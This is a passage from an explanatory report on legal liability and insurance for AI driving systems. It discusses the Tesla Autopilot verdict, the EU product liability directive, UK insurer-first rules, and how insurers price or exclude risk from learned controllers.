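| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, and Cadillac already blocked its own system elsewhere | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only that Cadillac, a hands-free system, had such a block |
| Tesla monitored drivers too weakly | McGee had ignored warnings so often that Autopilot locked him out 23 times in three months | Most makers checked for hands on the wheel, and only four cars used a camera to watch the driver |
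| The car did not brake or sound an alarm | It had detected the obstacles | Systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and braking for other objects would have caused false alarms |

Tesla also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs answered that his carelessness was foreseeable, because drivers pay less attention when a system usually drives well. In a report on an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better.

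The plaintiffs' evidence had gaps. Their expert Missy Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers, and she conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot. She also couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs blamed this uncertainty on complex algorithms that made the relationship between the systems "opaque".

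The plaintiffs could attack the lockout without solving that problem. McGee had already had one lockout on that journey, and he could end a lockout by briefly putting the car in park. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that one expert thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion speculation, but the judge let the jury hear it. It was probably the plaintiffs' best argument, because Tesla's system had recorded the misuse and a longer lockout required no new technology. Tesla had a stronger answer on braking, since the plaintiffs named no car from 2019 that would have stopped.

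### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The table combines figures from Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's motion and the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

| Damages | Jury's assessment | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
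| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $243 million |

McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement (Fortune, 2025). After the verdict, Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Bloom denied all three requests in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

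Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

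### The European Union's new rules

Victims of a similar crash will have an easier case under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

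Under the directive, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is explicitly liable for the harm this causes. It also remains liable for faults that its updates introduce, such as the one in Waymo's August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses. But releasing an improved network doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Tesla's main arguments in Florida would be weaker in Europe. Manufacturers must allow for some foreseeable misuse, including misuse caused by inattention, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a third person, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover the driver's share. With the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would owe $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million. But European courts usually award much less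 for suffering, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it is unclear how many countries will meet the deadline. People generally can't rely directly on an EU directive when suing a private company, so victims in a country that is late may have to use the older rules. National courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

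The old rules still apply to a car sold in 2025, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, counts as putting a new product on the market. Lawyers may therefore also dispute whether a retrained network changed the car's risks enough to bring it under the new rules.

### A crash that no test covered

Suppose the imagined robotaxi from the previous section reaches the market in 2027 and hits a man carrying a large mirror across the street. The mirror reflects empty road, so the network doesn't recognise him and the car doesn't brake. None of the maker's tests included a mirror. Under the directive, his claim could proceed as follows:

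1. He presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a video of the crash. The court then orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its logs, camera recordings and test results. It can require the maker to present them in a form that is easy to understand.
2. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, if the car broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary conditions. A car without a legally required data recorder would break such a rule.
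3. If none of these applies and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he has to show only that a defect is likely. The directive names machine learning as an example of such complexity, and he does not have to explain how the network works.
4. The maker can try to rebut any presumption, for example by showing that a careful human driver would have hit him too.

The man's lawyers could have engineers edit the mirror out of the recorded images and run the frozen model again. If the model now outputs a command to brake, its response to the mirror probably caused the crash. The test requires access to the model, so the duty to disclose evidence may help him more than the presumptions.

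The maker's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough, because it must prove that even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. To rebut this, the man could cite simulation tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, in which driving models drove into a wall with a photograph of a road on it. The relevant period can also include the time when the maker controls the car through updates, so a mirror crash in another company's fleet during that time could defeat the defence.

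Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is that the network fails on inputs unlike its training data, the defence should always fail, because engineers have known about that problem for years. If the defect is that the network overlooks people behind mirrors, the defence might sometimes succeed. The narrower description seems fairer, because a maker can test for mirrors but not for everything unfamiliar. But it leaves victims without compensation from the maker in the most novel cases. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product, and those that had already removed it may keep their rules. Finland and Luxembourg had removed it for all products under the old directive.

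### Britain's insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person, who does not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame.

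The man with the mirror would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that its network was defective. His compensation would not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen a mirror. The insurer would face that question when it tried to recover the money from the manufacturer, and it can afford experts more easily than he can.

The maker's incentive depends on whether insurers pursue these claims. An insurer that has paid £20,000 probably won't sue if a lawsuit about a neural network would cost £100,000. It would have a better reason to sue after fifty similar crashes. Its claim would also rest largely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't clearly cover software supplied without a physical product. Britain has not yet authorised any self-driving cars, so nobody knows how well recovery will work.

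### What certification is worth in court

Certification can give a maker a complete defence, but it rarely does. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous approval protects makers of medical devices from most claims under state law. Aircraft makers have no such general protection. In Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA certification of a design does not automatically bar lawsuits over it.

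Under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability, but compliance can still be useful evidence. In Florida it creates a presumption that the product is not defective, if the standard was mandatory and addressed the kind of harm that occurred. Without a federal standard for driving software, a robotaxi maker would have little to rely on. Tesla pointed to voluntary industry standards instead. The jury still found it liable, but those standards may matter more for the punitive damages. Tesla relies on a 2025 ruling, Tesla v. Banner, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards.

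In the EU, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. Compliance is only one factor a court considers when deciding whether a product is defective. Compliance excuses the maker only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if a rule forced it to use an unsafe braking pattern. In Britain, authorisation helps decide whether the insurer has to pay first, but it does not protect the maker from the insurer's later claim.

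There is a good case for treating certification only as evidence of care. If it were a complete defence, victims would bear the cost of whatever the authority and the maker had both missed. But makers would have less reason to seek voluntary certification if it counted for nothing.

### Safer cars or later ones

Supporters of strict liability argue that makers invest more in safety when they have to pay for the harm their products cause. The maker knows more about its network than any victim does, and it can change every car at once. Strict liability also gives the maker a reason to look for failures that no regulator has asked about.

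Tesla and its supporters make the opposite argument. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade associations, including one for insurers, warn that makers will abandon safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. Tesla adds that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. Neither document offers data on features that companies have withdrawn.

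The argument about delay is stronger for driverless cars that are safer than people. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and robotaxis would kill 20. The maker may have to pay for all 20 deaths but receives nothing from the 80 people it saved. Liability need not keep the safer car off the road, because somebody pays for human drivers' crashes too, and a robotaxi company can recover its costs through fares. Liability becomes a problem if courts award far more against a company than against a driver for the same injury, or if nobody can predict the amount.

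There is little direct evidence on how liability affects innovation in driverless cars, but economists have studied other products. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research among American manufacturers, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patenting of new medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits in the early 1990s made suppliers of the materials afraid of liability, even though those suppliers did not design the implants. A similar reaction from suppliers of cameras or driving models could delay robotaxis.

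A 1994 American law ended makers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents became about 14% less likely once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This finding supports Tesla's point that a driver's incentives matter too, but it has little bearing on robotaxis, because their passengers cannot make the car drive more carefully.

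Together, these studies support moderate and predictable liability rather than none. In Benavides, compensation made up only 18% of what Tesla owes, so most of the unpredictability came from the punitive award. A legislature could limit punitive awards and still make the company pay for the harm its cars cause.

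## How insurers price or refuse learned controllers

A company that may have to pay for crashes usually wants to insure against them. An insurer must then decide whether to quote a price, demand evidence first, or refuse, often before any court or safety authority has examined the controller.

### What goes into a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average cost. If one car in 100 causes a claim each year and the average claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200 per car. The insurer then adds its expenses and a charge for the risk that losses turn out much higher than expected.

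For ordinary cars the risk charge can be small, because random variation in claims averages out across many cars. Suppose 10,000 cars each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so a year with 150 claims would be extremely unlikely.

Now suppose the cars share their software, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in it causes 1,000 extra claims. The expected number rises by only 1, to 101, but the standard deviation more than triples:

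√(99 + 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 33

The expected loss has gone up by $2 per car. But if the fault occurs, the insurer has to pay about $22 million that year instead of $2 million. If it keeps an extra $20 million available, and its investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $160 per car.

Insuring more of the same cars does little to make total claims more predictable. If 100,000 cars had independent faults, the standard deviation would fall from about 10% of the expected claims to about 3%. With the shared fault, which would now cause 10,000 extra claims, it falls only from 33% to 31%. The insurer would do better to cover cars from several makers that use different software, or to pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

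The example also assumes that somebody knows the 0.1% figure. As with Waymo's crash record, a few years of claims would probably contain no such fault, so a price based on them would be too low. Capital rules may not correct this, because the EU requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and a single once-in-1,000-years fault is rarer than that.

Insurers' losses also depend on the size of each claim. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is a very large jury award. Tesla's share of the compensation in Benavides, about $43 million before punitive damages, equals more than 2,000 claims of $20,000.

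### What insurance claims show about Waymo

The best published claims data on driverless cars come from a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. They counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against the car's insurer, across 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which cover more than 500,000 claims across 200 billion miles, adjusted to the postal areas where Waymo drove. The ranges in the table are calculated exactly, treating claims as random counts and the human figure as certain.

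| Liability claims | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

Newer cars with driver assistance did only slightly better than the average human-driven car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts Waymo's advantage over these newer cars at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

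Liability claims are closer to what an insurer needs than crash counts, because Waymo will rarely face a claim when someone hits one of its cars from behind. But an injured person may take years to claim, so the latest miles in a study always look a little too safe. Waymo also supplied the data on its own cars, and its employees helped write the study. Swiss Re has a commercial reason to get such numbers right, but also a reason to want robotaxi companies as customers.

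The 2024 study extended an earlier one that covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than ten times the distance in the 2024 study. At the same claim rate, that distance would produce about 118 liability claims instead of 11, enough for a much more precise estimate. Yet Jang's paper, also from June 2026, still uses the liability rate from the 2024 study.

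Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, says insurers need credible data on how often losses occur, how severe they are, what caused them and what repairs cost before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones. The Swiss Re study provides data on how often losses occur for one company.

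### Pricing a new city or a new software release

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has any claims in a new city. The traditional tool is credibility theory, which combines a city's own record with the average:

estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of driving. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 5.59, but only 7.3 million miles of driving. Its Z was 0.115, which gives

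0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1

Even Phoenix, with 46.6 million miles, got a weight of only 0.46. The crashes counted are of every kind, regardless of fault, and are more than ten times as frequent as liability claims.

A city with no record has a Z of zero, so the formula gives it the average. Jang instead gives more weight to similar cities, judged by features such as junctions, pedestrians and past crashes. Boston resembles San Francisco, while Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The resulting forecasts are very wide. Miami's 95% range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250.

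The middle of each forecast also looks too low, so the method is more useful than these particular numbers. The middle values for the three new cities are between 0.7 and 1.2, but none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by roughly six for the version behind about 99% of the crashes. Including that effect would raise the forecasts to between 4 and 7 and might narrow the ranges.

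Software updates cause a similar problem. Public data distinguish only three versions of Waymo's software, far too few to show whether a particular release made the cars safer. An insurer, unlike outside researchers, can require mileage and claims data for each release as a condition of cover.

Insurers are writing contracts despite the thin data. *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that standard policies do not usually cover the risks of self-driving cars and humanoid robots, so insurers are adapting. Charging by the mile suits robotaxis because their exposure grows with the distance they drive, and the rate is easy to adjust when the software or the city changes. In September 2026, Waymo chose Allianz Partners for its planned service in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports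 that the deal covers fleet, general and product liability insurance, claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery.

### Half price for miles driven by Tesla's software

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Lemonade started in Arizona and planned to add Oregon. It uses data from the car to identify which miles the software drove, and said it would also consider the software version when setting prices.

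Lemonade said its data showed a much lower risk with the software on, but its announcement did not give the number of claims or miles behind the discount. That makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the software. Drivers may use it mostly on easy roads. Suppose people and the software both have 2 claims per million miles on freeways and 6 in cities (invented figures). If 80% of the software's miles are on freeways, compared with 40% of human miles, it will have 2.8 claims per million miles overall and people will have 4.4. The software would look 36% safer even though its claim rate is the same as people's on both kinds of road. Lemonade may have corrected for this, but outsiders cannot check.

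The driver must also supervise the software at all times. The discount therefore reflects the combined risk of driver and software, and is poor evidence of how the software would perform alone.

Lemonade's price gives some information that a press release doesn't, because Lemonade loses money if it is wrong. But an insurer can accept losses for a while to win customers and raise its rates at the next renewal. An authority that has certified an unsafe controller can't correct the mistake as easily.

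### What the AI exclusions reach

While motor insurers experiment with discounts, other insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. A general liability policy covers a business when it injures people or damages their property. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). Insurers' main worry is that one fault will cause many losses, as in the shared-fault example. Lyons describes a badly calibrated factory camera system that passes a whole defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

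In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, which *The coverage gap* quotes.

| Wording | What it excludes | Can it exclude physical harm? |
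|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Yes |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | No |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under cover for products and completed work | Yes |
| W.R. Berkley's proposal | Claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it | Only in policies that cover physical harm |

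CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a learning system, or a model trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. Most learned controllers were not built to create content, but an insurer could still argue that a steering command is a "response". American courts generally read an unclear exclusion in the customer's favour. The insurer would have an easier case with a driving model like Alpamayo, which writes text before it plans a path.

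Because the exclusion mentions code, it could apply to a controller that contains no neural network. If a programmer uses a language model to write a conventional braking program and a mistake in it injures somebody, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Yet the same exclusion might not apply to a small neural network that only calculates a braking distance.

Whether insurance covers a crash depends as much on the type of policy as on its wording. American general liability policies usually exclude vehicles that the business operates, so a robotaxi fleet relies on motor insurance, which the ISO forms do not change. The company that supplies the driving model is more exposed, because CG 35 08 applies to product liability coverage.

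Lyons's camera system only sorts good parts from bad in a factory, so the generative exclusion may not apply to it, but Berkley's wording clearly would. However, Berkley drafted it for policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and fiduciaries, and these policies seldom pay for physical injuries. If insurers copied the wording into general liability or product policies, it would become a serious obstacle for makers of learned controllers.

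Hospitals mostly insure patient injuries through malpractice policies, so they need to check those policies for separate exclusions. The maker of an insulin pump with a learned controller depends on product liability insurance and has the same argument about "responses" as the driving company. A system that writes dosing instructions in words falls much more clearly under the generative exclusion.

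It is unclear how many policies contain any of this wording. In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were seeking permission to restrict AI claims, but AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. In July 2026, a lawyer told Jergler that filings were rising and that nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. By November 2026, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* described the exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies.

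### Explicit cover and specialist policies

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were responding to silent AI by adding wording to major commercial policies that expressly includes AI, while American insurers concentrated on exclusions. With explicit wording, a customer doesn't have to argue over whether a steering command is a response. The wording doesn't necessarily increase the payout, because the insurer can still set a low limit or attach conditions.

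Specialist insurers sell policies that cover only AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

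A policy that pays when a model's performance declines comes close to insurance against distribution shift, and it gives the insurer a reason to test the model before selling the policy. But it suits chatbots better than controllers. A driving network that overlooks a man carrying a mirror has not become less accurate on average, and it may have had the same fault when the insurer tested it. A policy for physical harm therefore has to cover the injury itself, whether or not performance has declined.

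### Can insurers act as private regulators?

The argument for insurers as regulators is that they profit from preventing losses. LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurers want to reduce risks so that they can offer cheaper premiums and win customers, and that once they have sold a policy they gain directly from every accident avoided. They can offer training or monitor how policyholders behave. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* gives the example of cyber insurance, where applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay less if their safeguards are good. For a learned controller, an insurer could ask for stress tests, a verified fallback or an outside review of the safety case, and charge less for each.

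Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that customers have less reason to be careful because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurers act as regulators only if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he also describes cases where insurers failed as regulators. Some set prices too low to gain market share, and others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

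Evidence from ordinary driving is mixed on whether insurance makes drivers safer. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them became about 30% safer while they were monitored. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance coverage in American states had led to more road deaths. Both studies measured effects on human drivers. Nobody has yet shown that an insurer's demands made a learned controller safer, so claims that they will are predictions.

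The prediction is most plausible for frequent, minor crashes. If a software release doubled Waymo's minor crashes, its insurers would soon notice and could raise the price. But Trout expects insurers to add little for small risks and for harm to a product's own customers, since makers already have market reasons to prevent those. He sees more potential for insurers to help with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, but a new controller has no data on those losses.

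Policy limits further reduce the insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. California requires companies that run driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Suppose a policy has that limit, and a software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. An audit that halved the chance would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year, but it would save the insurer only $2,500. If the audit cost $50,000, the insurer would not pay for it. A maker with few assets might not either, because it could go bankrupt instead of paying the damages above the limit.

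Competition can weaken the remaining standards. An insurer that demands an expensive audit may lose the customer to one that asks only for a questionnaire, and for years the second insurer's claims record will look just as good. Large companies can also avoid outside insurers by carrying their own losses or owning the insurer. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, which they might own jointly, and barring any developer from using an insurer it owns alone. This would stop insurers from competing by lowering their standards, but if the single insurer understood the technology poorly, its mistakes would affect every developer.

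Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) warns that this retreat could slow the adoption of AI and proposes four policy measures to build an insurance market that speeds it up. Insurers have already introduced new exclusions, but the slowdown is a forecast, and it is more plausible for small companies than for large ones. Waymo kept expanding in 2026 while exclusions spread, but a small maker of hospital robots may be unable to sell to a hospital that requires its suppliers to have liability cover.

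A blanket exclusion is also a poor way to regulate learned controllers because it treats them all alike. A maker that has proved properties of its network and added a verified fallback loses its cover just as a maker that has done neither does, so the exclusion gives neither a reason to improve. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets a more precise condition, under which an insurer may refuse to pay policyholders for their own injuries if they were hurt because they failed to install an update they knew was safety-critical.

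Governments can bring insurers back by sharing the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of any very large loss if insurers offered the cover. A similar arrangement for shared software faults would make them easier to insure. But the more of the loss the government covers, the less an insurer gains from checking the software.
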